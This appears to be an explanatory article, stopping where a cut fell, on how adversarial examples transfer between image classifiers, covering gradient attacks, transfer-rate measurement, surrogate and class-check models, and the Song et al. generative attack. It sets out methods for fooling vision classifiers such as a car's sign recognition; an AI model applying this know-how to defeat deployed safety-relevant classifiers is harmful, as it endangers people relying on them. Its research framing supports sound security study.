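# Transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers, and how an independent auxiliary model helps an attacker

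## Adversarial examples and the two uses of an auxiliary model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it, without changing its true class. It is usually a photograph with slightly altered pixels. For example, people may still see a stop sign while the classifier outputs "speed limit". Such an image often fools more than one classifier, and may do so even when the classifiers have different designs and training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare images on their own model and then use them against a model they cannot inspect.

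The model under attack is the target classifier. Any other model the attacker uses to make or select images is an auxiliary model. Auxiliary models help in two different ways, and these conflict with each other. Understanding why requires a little of the mathematics of classifiers.

### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns one score per class, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_k(x)$. The image is a list of pixel values, usually between 0 and 1, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as the model's confidence in each class.

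All the images that receive a given label make up the decision region of that class, and two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie. Let $y$ be the source class, meaning the class that the image truly shows before the attack, as people would label it. The margin is the score of the source class minus the highest other score:

$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} Z_c(x).$$

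A positive margin means a correct label, and a negative one means that the image has fooled the model.

To shrink the margin, an attacker needs a direction in which to change the image, and can find one using the loss that the network was trained to minimise. This loss, $L(x, y)$, is small when the model gives the true class high confidence (the common cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that confidence). Training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's parameters, whereas an attacker holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. Each entry of the resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding pixel value rose. A step along the gradient raises the loss and usually lowers the margin.

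Most attacks limit the size of the change, usually measured by the L2 or L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value change at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. On a 224-by-224 photograph, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.

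The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, does use the full allowance everywhere. It computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

so that each pixel value goes up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a fast attack from the view that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. If a score is close to $w \cdot x + b$, a step of $\epsilon$ in the direction of each weight's sign changes it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each term is tiny, but there are 150,528 of them. Later attacks take many smaller steps and clip the image back inside the limit after each one.

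### What the size limit is for

The limit on the change lets researchers apply the original image's label to the altered one. Only the original has been labelled, and researchers assume that an image close enough to it belongs to the same class. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls it a common misconception that the limit exists to keep the change invisible.

Whether that assumption holds depends on the norm. Goodfellow compared distances between handwritten digits from MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L2, the nearest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moved it farther, 4.8 from the clean version, yet it was still a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. In L-infinity, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3,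 compared with 0.76 between the nearest pair of different digits.

An attacker has no obligation to stay near an existing image at all. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, point out that someone who wants to mislead a car need not put stickers on a stop sign. They could manufacture a new sign, with another font or a smaller size, so long as people still recognise it. To define this case they introduce an oracle $o(x)$, which returns the label that people would give. With $f$ as the target classifier, an ordinary adversarial example is an image $x$ for which some correctly labelled test image $x_0$ exists with

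$$\|x - x_0\| \leq \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_0) = o(x_0) = o(x) \neq f(x).$$

An unrestricted adversarial example only has to satisfy $o(x) \neq f(x)$, so every ordinary adversarial example is also an unrestricted one. The true class of an ordinary adversarial example is easy to infer from the labelled image it is close to. When an unrestricted example has no such neighbour, its true class has to be established in some other way.

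Attacks also differ in whether they are untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must output a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are usually harder. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition, who must be mistaken for somebody with access rather than for a random stranger.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's architecture and parameters, and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attack does not use the parameters or gradients. Goodfellow complains that authors use the term "black-box" inconsistently, and the surveys do define it differently. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe a black-box attacker as one who can only send queries to the system. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling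 into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count three kinds of black-box attack: those that use the target classifier's scores, those that use only its final label, and those that rely on transfer and need no contact with the target before the attack itself.

### How transfer came to light, and how to count it

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". To test whether the changes that fool a network are specific to its training run, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves, trained networks on each half, and altered test images until one network mislabelled all of them. A network trained on the other half mislabelled 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged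 the changes by roughly half, without altering their direction, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of the new size. From the second network to the first, it was 27%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later called this generalisation across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples.

Percentages like these are loosely called transfer rates. Strictly, the transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that another model also mislabels, and it depends heavily on which images are counted in the denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by every image the attack produced, whether or not it fooled the model used to make it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides only by those that fooled that model. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images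 Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, also require both models to have labelled the clean image correctly.

The condition on the clean image keeps a model's existing errors from being counted as transfer. In the 2013 experiments, a deliberately crude linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the adversarial images made using a small neural network. It also mislabelled 21.2% of the same images before they were altered, so the attack did not increase its overall error rate.

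The two ways of counting can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that both models label the same 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and that the target classifier gets the other 100 wrong. An attack on the auxiliary model fools it on 500 of the 900, and the target classifier mislabels 200 of those 500. The target classifier also mislabels 30 of the 400 images on which the attack failed, and it still gets the original 100 wrong. Its error rate over all images is therefore 330 out of 1,000, or 33%. Counting only the images that both models had labeled correctly and that then fooled the auxiliary model gives 200 out of 500, or 40%. If a stronger attack fooled the auxiliary model on all 900 and 40% of these again transferred, the first figure would rise to 46% while the second stayed at 40%.

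The second count is the right one for judging whether two models share errors, because it excludes both the target classifier's ordinary mistakes and the attack's failures on its own model. A count over all attempts is more useful to an attacker who only wants to know how many will succeed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports one measure of each type. Targeted attacks also need a stricter numerator. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports a separate rate for them, in which the second model must assign an image the same chosen wrong class that the first model did.

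Filtering has a drawback, because it changes which images are tested. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the clean images that seven ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly, which left 19,025 images, or 38% of the validation set. About half of these changed label on at least one model under plain noise or a shift in contrast, without any attack. Transfer success could also differ by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 images. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore reflect only the choice of images.

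Unrestricted examples have no clean original to test, so the filter cannot work in this form. Song and colleagues had people look at each generated image and measured transfer only on images that a majority judged to show the intended class.

### One stop sign, two jobs

Suppose an attacker has a photograph $x$ of a stop sign and wants a car's target classifier $f$ to give it some other label. The attacker has no access to $f$ and cannot compute its gradient, but can compute the gradient of their own network $g$, which is trained on traffic signs. They change the photograph in the direction that raises the loss of $g$, hoping that the loss of $f$ rises too. An auxiliary model used to find the direction of the change is called a surrogate (also a "source model" or "substitute model").

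How much of the effect carries over depends, for a small step, on an angle. If the attacker moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $g$, the loss of $f$ changes by approximately

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_f\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' loss gradients at $x$. The cosine is known as the gradient alignment. At 1, the surrogate's gradient is as good as the target classifier's own. At 0, a small step does nothing to first order, and below 0 it makes $f$ more confident of the stop sign. Real attacks take larger steps than this formula strictly covers. In the end the attacker needs one altered photograph that both $g$ and $f$ mislabel, in other words an error that the two models share.

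An attacker can also design a new sign instead of starting from a photograph, using a program that generates candidate images. If $f$ outputs "speed limit" for a candidate, $f$ could have made a mistake, but the design could equally have drifted so far that it no longer shows a stop sign. In that case, $f$ may well be right and the attacker has achieved nothing. Song and colleagues settled such cases by showing each image to five paid workers and taking the majority vote. That works for a final evaluation but is impractical during a search that alters the image hundreds of times.

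A second classifier $h$ can replace the workers. The attacker keeps a candidate only if $h$ labels it a stop sign, or includes $h$'s confidence in "stop sign" in the quantity that the search maximises, as Song and colleagues do in their generative attack. An auxiliary classifier used this way is a class check. Its purpose is to keep the image a stop sign, and it need not help fool $f$, because other parts of the attack do that.

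The attacker wants candidates that are genuine stop signs but that $f$ mislabels. If $h$ tends to make the same mistakes as $f$, it will reject exactly these candidates. In the extreme case where $h$ and $f$ are the same function, no image can satisfy the attacker, because one classifier would have to give it two different labels. To be a useful class check, $h$ must be right where $f$ is wrong. Differing from $f$ is not enough, since a classifier that guesses at random also differs from $f$ but cannot tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign.

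Both requirements can be written as probabilities over altered images that still show a stop sign. The surrogate is useful when

$$P(f \text{ mislabels } x' \mid g \text{ mislabels } x')$$

is high, and the class check when

$$P(h \text{ mislabels } x' \mid f \text{ mislabels } x')$$

is low. Each measures how far an auxiliary model's errors overlap with those of the target classifier, and the attacker wants the overlap to be large in one case and small in the other. This would cause no difficulty if attackers could pick the overlap they needed. Usually they train a network on whatever traffic-sign images they can get, and the 2013 experiments suggest that such a network will share some of the target classifier's errors even if the two never saw a training image in common. The same tendency that makes it a plausible surrogate counts against it as a class check.

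## The conjecture that an uncorrelated classifier keeps images in their class

Song and colleagues suggested that a class check works because it is uncorrelated with the target classifier. They made the suggestion in one sentence, while explaining a term in the loss function of their generative attack. Judging it requires knowing what the rest of the attack does.

### The generator and the search

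The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

Song and colleagues chose the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) because it gives control over the class of the generated image. Its generator $G(z, y)$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, and a label $y$, and returns an image meant to show class $y$. A third network, the auxiliary classifier $h$, learns to label real images. Training rewards the generator for images that $h$ labels as $y$.

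They built one AC-GAN for each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted into female and male). They trained each AC-GAN on the whole dataset, including the test images, assuming that attackers can obtain a large number of images. They trained the target classifiers on the training images alone, so each AC-GAN's training data included all the images used to train the target classifier.

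Once the AC-GAN is ready, the attacker leaves its weights alone and searches over the latent code. For a source class $y$ and a chosen wrong class $t$, the search starts from a random code $z^0$ and uses gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log f(t \mid x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log h(y \mid x), \qquad x = G(z, y).$$

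Here $f(t \mid x)$ is the target classifier's confidence in the chosen wrong class, $h(y \mid x)$ is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the source class, $m$ is the length of the latent code, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The attack is white-box because the search needs the gradient of $f$.

The first term falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second is zero while every entry of the code stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, and grows in proportion to any excess. Song and colleagues included it because the search might otherwise arrive at the same image for a class every time. It also helps preserve the class, because the starting image $G(z^0, y)$ very probably shows $y$ and a nearby code should give a similar image. The third term is the class check, which falls as $h$ becomes more confident in the source class.

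After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment, the program tests whether $f$ now outputs $t$. If it does not, the search restarts from a new random code. The program does not run a similar test on $h$, so the class check guides the search but does not filter the results, and the program can still accept an image that $h$ assigns to another class.

A second version of the attack also adds noise to the generated image, up to a fixed limit per pixel, and optimises the noise together with the code.

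### The wording of the conjecture, and whether anyone tested it

Song and colleagues "hypothesize" that the auxiliary classifier is "relatively uncorrelated" with the target classifier, which "can possibly promote the generated images to reside in class" $y$. They did not test this hypothesis. They report neither the correlation between $h$ and $f$ nor a comparison of the attack with and without the third term.

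The paper's list of settings gives the weight $\lambda_2$ as zero in all four MNIST attacks, so the class check was switched off. It was on, with a weight of 100, only for SVHN and CelebA. The MNIST experiments include the attacks on certified classifiers and the whole study of transfer, which are the results the abstract and introduction emphasise.

The paper does measure how often the images stay in class. Every image in the table below fools its target classifier, and each percentage is the share of images that a majority of five paid workers assigned to the source class. Two of the target classifiers, the Raghunathan and Kolter–Wong networks, are certified, which means they come with a proof that, for a stated share of images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the label. The others underwent adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during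 training.

| Dataset | Target classifier | Weight of the class check | In source class, no added noise | In source class, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raghunathan network | 0 | 86.6% | not run |
| MNIST | Kolter–Wong network | 0 | 88.8% | not run |
| MNIST | Madry network | 0 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 100 | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | ResNet | 100 | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The rows with the check do not look clearly better than those without it, but the comparison is inconclusive because the datasets differ. House numbers are messier than MNIST digits, and CelebA has only two classes. A proper test would run the attack twice on the same dataset and change only $\lambda_2$.

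The averages also hide poor results for one digit. Of the images meant to show a 1, workers recognised only 48.3% as 1s in the attack on the Raghunathan network and 57.3% in the attack on the Kolter–Wong network. The figure was above 80% for every other digit. A majority vote can also hide considerable disagreement, since all five workers agreed on only about half of the images, depending on the dataset.

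### The argument written out

Song and colleagues do not spell out why a lack of correlation should help. A reconstruction of their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The auxiliary classifier is usually right about the true class of an image.
2. Given the true class, its errors are independent of the target classifier's errors.
3. So an image that fools the target classifier and passes the check is probably still in its source class.

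"Independent" has several possible senses, and the one needed here concerns errors on images of the same true class. The conclusion also depends on a quantity that appears in neither premise, namely how many of the images were still in class before the check. Bayes' rule shows how the pieces combine. Let $S$ mean that the image still shows its source class, $F$ that the target classifier gives it some other label, and $C$ that it passes the check. Then

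$$\frac{P(S \mid F, C)}{P(\text{not } S \mid F, C)} = \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(\text{not } S \mid F)} \times \frac{P(C \mid S, F)}{P(C \mid \text{not } S, F)}.$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an image is in class by the ratio of the pass rate for in-class images to the pass rate for other images. Premise 1 is that this ratio is large on images in general. The attacker cares only about images that fool the target classifier, and premise 2 is needed for the ratio to be large on those too.

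As an invented example, suppose that an attack has produced 1,000 images to which the target classifier gives a label other than the source class, and that 600 of them still show that class. The check passes 95% of these 600 and 10% of the other 400, so it keeps 570 + 40 = 610 images. It raises the share that still show the source class from 60% to 93% (570 of 610) and discards only 30 of the original 600.

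Now suppose premise 2 fails, and in-class images that fool the target classifier often fool the checker too. The check passes only 30% of the 600 in-class images and still passes 10% of the 400 others. It keeps 180 + 40 = 220 images, of which 82% are in class. The share of images kept falls from 61% to 22%, and the attacker discards 420 images that would have worked. If the pass rate for in-class images fell to 10%, the two rates would be equal and the check would be no better than discarding images at random.

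The second calculation somewhat understates how well the checker filters, because it leaves the pass rate for drifted images at 10%. The target classifier often correctly labels an image that has drifted into the wrong class. A checker that resembles the target classifier will tend to do the same, and so reject the image. If the pass rate for drifted images fell to 3%, the check would keep 180 + 12 = 192 images, and 94% of them would be in class. Shared errors are certain to reduce the number of usable images the attacker keeps, but their effect on the purity of the kept images depends on how often the checker passes drifted ones.

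### How many images are in class before the check

The 60% in the example is invented, but Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the corresponding quantity in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They generated images with an ordinary class-conditional GAN for MNIST, without trying to fool the target classifier, and kept those that it mislabeled. According to paid workers, only 66% of these showed the class requested from the generator. For images that the target classifier assigned to one chosen wrong class, the figure was 58% on average.

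This is a selection effect, because a collection of disagreements between the generator and the target classifier will contain many of the generator's failures even if they are rare overall. If the pass rates from the first example (95% and 10%) hold, a class check would raise Dunn and colleagues' 66% to about 95%.

The starting share also depends on the target classifier. Dunn and colleagues then trained the generator to fool the target classifier, which raised the figure from 66% to 80%. Against a classifier without special protection, the same method reached 90%. A robust classifier makes fewer mistakes for an attack to exploit, so when it disagrees with the generator, it is right more often.

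### Whether the auxiliary classifier is right about these images

Good classifiers label well over 99% of ordinary MNIST test images correctly. Premise 1 requires this accuracy to hold for images that a generator produces after a search, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

One limitation is that the auxiliary classifier must always choose a class. Song and colleagues gave their workers an "N/A" button for images that showed no digit, but a ten-class network has no such option. They also mention earlier work on "fooling images", patterns that mean nothing to people but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. In *AT-GAN* (2019), Wang, He and colleagues object that the attack still needs human evaluation, because a correct label from the auxiliary classifier cannot guarantee that an image looks realistic to a person. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which proposes a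 standard procedure for human studies of unrestricted attacks, surveyed the existing image-based methods and found that they needed more human evaluation.

The other reason is specific to AC-GAN, whose generator is trained to make images to which $h$ gives the requested label. If $h$ labels some poorly drawn 1s as 1s, training against $h$ does not discourage the generator from drawing them. Agreement between $h$ and the requested label is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a classifier that had no part in training the generator. The conjecture concerns only the correlation between the checker and the target classifier, but the checker also needs to be independent of the generator whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

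### Whether its errors are independent of the target classifier's

No figures exist for the correlation between Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier and their target classifiers, but their transfer study includes something close to the measurement premise 2 requires. They took the in-class images that fooled the adversarially trained Madry network and gave them to five other MNIST classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

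| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Generated images that fool the Madry network | The same attack with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan network (certified) | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter–Wong network (certified) | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

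The paper's headline result on transfer, that the attack reduced the accuracy of an unseen certified classifier by 35.2%, comes from the last row. The drop is in percentage points, from 98.2% to 63.0%, and the attack that produced it added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, three times the size that the network's certificate covers. Without the noise, accuracy fell by 13.9 points. Both versions of the attack ran with the class check off, so neither result is evidence for or against the check.

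The table is more informative as a measure of how often in-class images that fool the target classifier would pass an attacker's class check, $P(C \mid S, F)$. People had confirmed that all these images were in class, so if an attacker had used one of the five networks as the check, the pass rate would have been that network's accuracy. The accuracies are between 77% and 95% without noise, and between 63% and 85% with noise.

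If the other classifiers' errors were fully independent of the Madry network's, their error rates would be the same on generated images that fool the Madry network as on similar images that do not. On images generated without added noise that fool the Madry network, the Kolter–Wong network has an error rate of 15.7%, compared with 1.8% on ordinary test images. For the ordinarily trained Madry architecture, the rate rises from 0.5% to 4.9%. Some of this increase may have nothing to do with the Madry network, because generated digits can be odd in ways that make them hard for any classifier. Song and colleagues do not give the error rates on generated images that the Madry network labels correctly, which would be needed to separate the two causes. An attacker loses usable images in either case.

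These networks therefore probably aren't independent, but this does much less harm than in the invented bad case, where the pass rate was 30%. With the table's worst figure, 63%, and the other invented numbers unchanged, the check would keep 418 of the 1,000 images, and 378 of those (90%) would be in class. So a checker can still be worth using even if it shares a fair number of errors with the target classifier.

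These pass rates come from images that nobody had optimised against the five networks. Song and colleagues' attack uses the checker's own gradient in its search.

### Fooling the checker as well

The first and third terms of the loss are both low when $f$ outputs $t$ and $h$ outputs $y$. This can happen with an image of class $y$ that $f$ mislabels or an image of class $t$ that $h$ mislabels. The attacker wants only the first kind, but these two terms do not distinguish between them. Following the gradient of a network's confidence in a label is also the standard way to make an adversarial example against that network, so the search may end up attacking $h$.

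Which of the two networks is fooled should depend on which is easier to fool. On SVHN and CelebA, where the attack used the auxiliary classifier as a check, the target classifiers had undergone adversarial training, while the auxiliary classifier had ordinary AC-GAN training and was therefore probably easier to fool.

In the invented example, an attack on the checker would raise the pass rate for images that have left their class. If that rate rose from 10% to 60%, the check would keep 570 + 240 = 810 images, of which only 70% would be in class. This failure is harder to notice than errors the checker shares with the target classifier, which make it reject most of the candidates and so show the attacker that something is wrong. If the search fools the checker, nearly every image passes, and without human labels the attack appears to be succeeding.

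A natural reply is that the search can only reach images the generator produces from latent codes close to the starting code, which gives an image of class $y$. An ordinary attack on the checker has far more freedom because it can change each pixel separately.

Song and colleagues offer a mathematical argument in support of this, although they present it as an explanation of why their attack works in general and not as a defence of the class check. They consider a linear map with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs whose weights are independent random numbers no larger than $K$ in size. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

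$$\epsilon K m\left(1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}}\right).$$

The bound shrinks when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator turns a short code into a whole image, while a classifier turns a whole image into a few scores, so the generator should be the more stable of the two. If a small change in the code makes the target classifier change its label, it is more likely that the classifier has made a mistake than that the image has changed class.

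The argument is suggestive at best. Trained networks are not linear, their weights are not independent random numbers, and Song and colleagues say they have not proved the non-linear case. The bound also controls only the average change per pixel, which does not determine the class. The closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST were 2.83 apart in L2, a root-mean-square difference of about 0.1 per pixel over 784 pixels. A modest average change can therefore turn one digit into another if it falls on the right pixels.

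The reply has better experimental evidence. On MNIST, between 85% and 89% of the images that fooled the target classifier stayed in their class without any class check, so the generator and the limit on the code must have been responsible. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a higher figure for a stronger generator, Style-GAN, on photographs of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and their majority vote matched the true label for 99.2% of the images. Half of the images were easier to recognise because they differed little from the generator's unaltered output, but the vote still matched for 98.7% of the other half.

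The protection is weaker when the attacker retrains the generator, as Dunn and colleagues did. They compared the gradient that made images more realistic with the gradient that made them fool the target classifier. When training began from random weights, the cosine between the two drifted towards −1, so the gradients became nearly opposite. Starting from a generator that could already draw digits greatly reduced this conflict. Even then, the fooling objective could dominate training, and almost every image fooled the classifier but looked unrealistic, so its true class might have changed. They had to alternate between training for realism and training to fool the classifier to prevent this.

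With this reply, the attack still works, but the class check becomes less useful. If 99.2% of the images are already in class, a check with the pass rates of the first example would raise this to 99.9% and discard about 5% of the in-class images. The check helps most when the generator is poor, but a poor generator also does the least to keep the checker from being fooled.

### Ranking finished images instead of steering the search

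An attacker can avoid much of this problem by using the checker only after the search. Zhang and Wischik (2023) designed such an attack in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective*. It starts from a real image and replaces the AC-GAN with an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number, its energy, which is low for images that resemble its training data. They trained a separate model for each original digit, using copies that they had rotated, rescaled or smoothly distorted in ways that should not change what the digit is. A random search then draws images that have low energy and that the target classifier tends to assign to the chosen wrong class.

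From 2,000 draws, the program keeps only the images that the target classifier gives the chosen wrong label. It ranks these by the probability an auxiliary classifier assigns to the source class and keeps a fixed percentage from the top. It then selects the 100 remaining images with the lowest energy.

Since no gradient passes through the auxiliary classifier, the search cannot optimize an image to raise that classifier's score. Picking the highest-ranked images still favours those on which the classifier is overconfident, but choosing among at most 2,000 finished candidates exploits these errors much less than hundreds of gradient steps would. But ranking keeps the same percentage of candidates however bad they are, so a batch in which no image shows the source class would still yield 100 results.

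Zhang and Wischik added the ranking because some low-energy images looked poor, and these often had a low probability for the source class under the auxiliary classifier. Their example is an attack meant to make the target classifier label a 0 as a 1. From 4,641 images that had fooled the target classifier, they show the 100 with the lowest energy beside the 100 with the lowest energy among the top 10% by the auxiliary classifier's ranking. This directly compares results with and without a class check, which Song and colleagues never did. However, it covers only one pair of digits, and readers have to judge the images by eye, without counts from human labellers.

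Human annotators labelled only images made with the complete method. In the 2023 version, a majority of five annotators put 96.2% of the MNIST images and 86.3% of the SVHN images in their source class. Song and colleagues reported 85.2% and 84.2% for the same kinds of target classifier, but Zhang and Wischik give these figures only for reference, because different people did the labelling. In a 2024 revision, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik reported 92.6% for MNIST. All the images fooled the target classifier, because the program discards those that don't. In four tests of transfer to other classifiers, the success rates were 61.4%, 24.3%, 18.5% and 39.2%.

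The 92.6% human score largely reflects a setting the researchers chose, rather than the effect of the class check. The revised study tuned every attack it compared so that about 90% of its images would keep their class, which made it fair to compare how well the attacks fooled classifiers. The improvement on Song and colleagues' 85.2% in the first version is just as hard to interpret, because the energy-based model, the use of a real starting image and the final selection by energy were also new. Isolating the check's effect would require selecting images from the same pool that fools the target classifier, with and without the ranking, and having people label both sets.

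The transfer figures are also hard to interpret as a measure of shared errors, because the ranking affects them. It favours images that one classifier confidently assigns to the source class, and if classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, these images are the least likely to fool another. The ranking helps keep images in their class, but it probably also reduces transfer somewhat.

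## What it means for two classifiers to be independent

When people call two classifiers independent, they may mean any of five things:

- Separate training: whoever trained one model had no access to the other's parameters or outputs.
- Disjoint data: no image appears in both training sets.
- Independent natural errors: among ordinary images of the same true class, neither model errs more often where the other errs.
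- Independent adversarial errors: the same holds for images that an attacker has altered or generated.
- Orthogonal gradients: at a typical image the two loss gradients meet at nearly a right angle, so the gradient alignment is close to 0.

An attacker can sometimes confirm that two models were trained separately or on disjoint data. But the attack depends on the models' errors on adversarial images, which can't be determined just from knowing how the models were trained. Song and colleagues called their auxiliary classifier "relatively uncorrelated" with the target classifier, though the two were trained separately on overlapping data.

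### Agreement and the true class

Two accurate classifiers cannot be uncorrelated in their labels. If each is right about 95% of images, there are at most 10% on which either errs, so they agree on at least 90%. With ten equally common classes, unrelated labels would agree on only 10%. The models agree so often because both follow the truth, and this is no evidence that they share mistakes. "Uncorrelated" therefore has to mean independent given the true class $y$. Among images that show a stop sign, for instance, learning that $g$ has erred should not change the probability that $f$ has:

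$$P(f \text{ errs and } g \text{ errs} \mid y) = P(f \text{ errs} \mid y)\, P(g \text{ errs} \mid y).$$

The phi coefficient measures departures from this rule. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each model errs. If the error rates are $p_f$ and $p_g$, and both models err on a share $p_{fg}$ of the images, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{fg} - p_f\, p_g}{\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)\, p_g(1-p_g)}}.$$

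Suppose that each model errs on 5% of stop-sign images and that both err on the same 3%. If their errors were independent, both would err on only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the images.

| Outcome | If errors were independent | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only $f$ wrong | 4.75% | 2% |
| Only $g$ wrong | 4.75% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |

Here $\phi = (0.03 - 0.0025)/(0.05 \times 0.95) \approx 0.58$. A value of 0 would mean independence, and 1 would mean that the models err on exactly the same images.

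The models' agreement rate would hardly show this dependence. Both are right on 93% of the images, compared with about 90% if their errors were independent, but joint errors are twelve times as common. An attacker who used $g$ to check the class of such images would notice the dependence, because $g$ would reject 60% of the stop signs that $f$ mislabels, while an independent checker with the same accuracy would reject 5%.

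Phi can mislead when the error rates differ, because its maximum is then below 1. If $f$ errs on 5% of images and $g$ on 1%, and $f$ errs wherever $g$ does, phi is only 0.44. Phi also doesn't show why errors coincide. Suppose that one stop-sign photograph in twelve is badly blurred, and that each model errs on 60% of the blurred ones, independently of the other, and on none of the rest. Each model then errs on 5% of the photographs and both err on 3%, exactly as in the table. Their errors coincide because the blurred photographs are hard, not because the models share a quirk. The same problem arises in transfer experiments, since almost any change to an image may make it harder for every classifier.

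### Why adversarial errors need their own test

Training two classifiers separately does little to guarantee that they are independent. If two engineers train on the same images with the same code and random seed, they will get practically the same network, even if they have never communicated. The two networks will make the same errors on both natural and adversarial images.

Disjoint data rules out this case but still leaves shared errors, as the 2013 experiments on separate halves of MNIST showed.

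Measuring errors directly on natural images can also fail, because an attacker may change something that never varies in those images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found such a feature in MNIST, where border pixels are almost always 0 in natural images but have small positive values in typical adversarial examples.

A toy example shows how much this could matter. Describe each image by three numbers, $u$, $v$ and $b$. The number $u$ is +1 for 95% of stop signs and −1 for the other 5%, and the reverse for all other signs. The number $v$ behaves in the same way but is independent of $u$ given the true class. The third number, $b$, is the brightness of the border, which is 0 in every natural image. Let the two models output "stop sign" when their scores are positive:

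$$\text{score}_f = u - 10b, \qquad \text{score}_g = v - 10b.$$

On natural images, each model errs 5% of the time and both err together 0.25% of the time, so phi is exactly 0. If an attacker who has only $g$ raises $b$ from 0 to 0.2, neither score can exceed 1 − 2 = −1, so both models mislabel every stop sign. Testing on natural images could not have revealed this, however many were used. The gradients of the two scores, (1, 0, −10) and (0, 1, −10), have a cosine of 0.99, so independent errors on natural images do not imply orthogonal gradients either. The example assumes that both models respond to the border in the same way. Real networks would need some reason to do so, since they cannot learn it from training images in which the border never varies.

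Orthogonality between two classifiers' gradients at an image describes only the effect of tiny steps from that image. When the attacker takes a longer step, even a small positive alignment between the gradients can be enough for the attack to transfer.

Adversarial errors therefore need a separate test. If every altered image in a set fools $g$, then $g$'s errors do not vary and phi is undefined. The experimenter needs to compare $f$'s error rate on that set with its error rate on a second set, altered by the same amount but without reference to $g$. Adding random noise is the simplest way to make the second set. If $f$ mislabels 40% of the images that fool $g$ and 35% of the noisy ones, most of its errors on the first set come from the damage to the images and have little to do with $g$.

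### Separate halves of one dataset

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tested how little two models could have in common before adversarial examples stopped transferring between them. Nearly all of their results come from convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, and some groups did not compare their attacks with noise.

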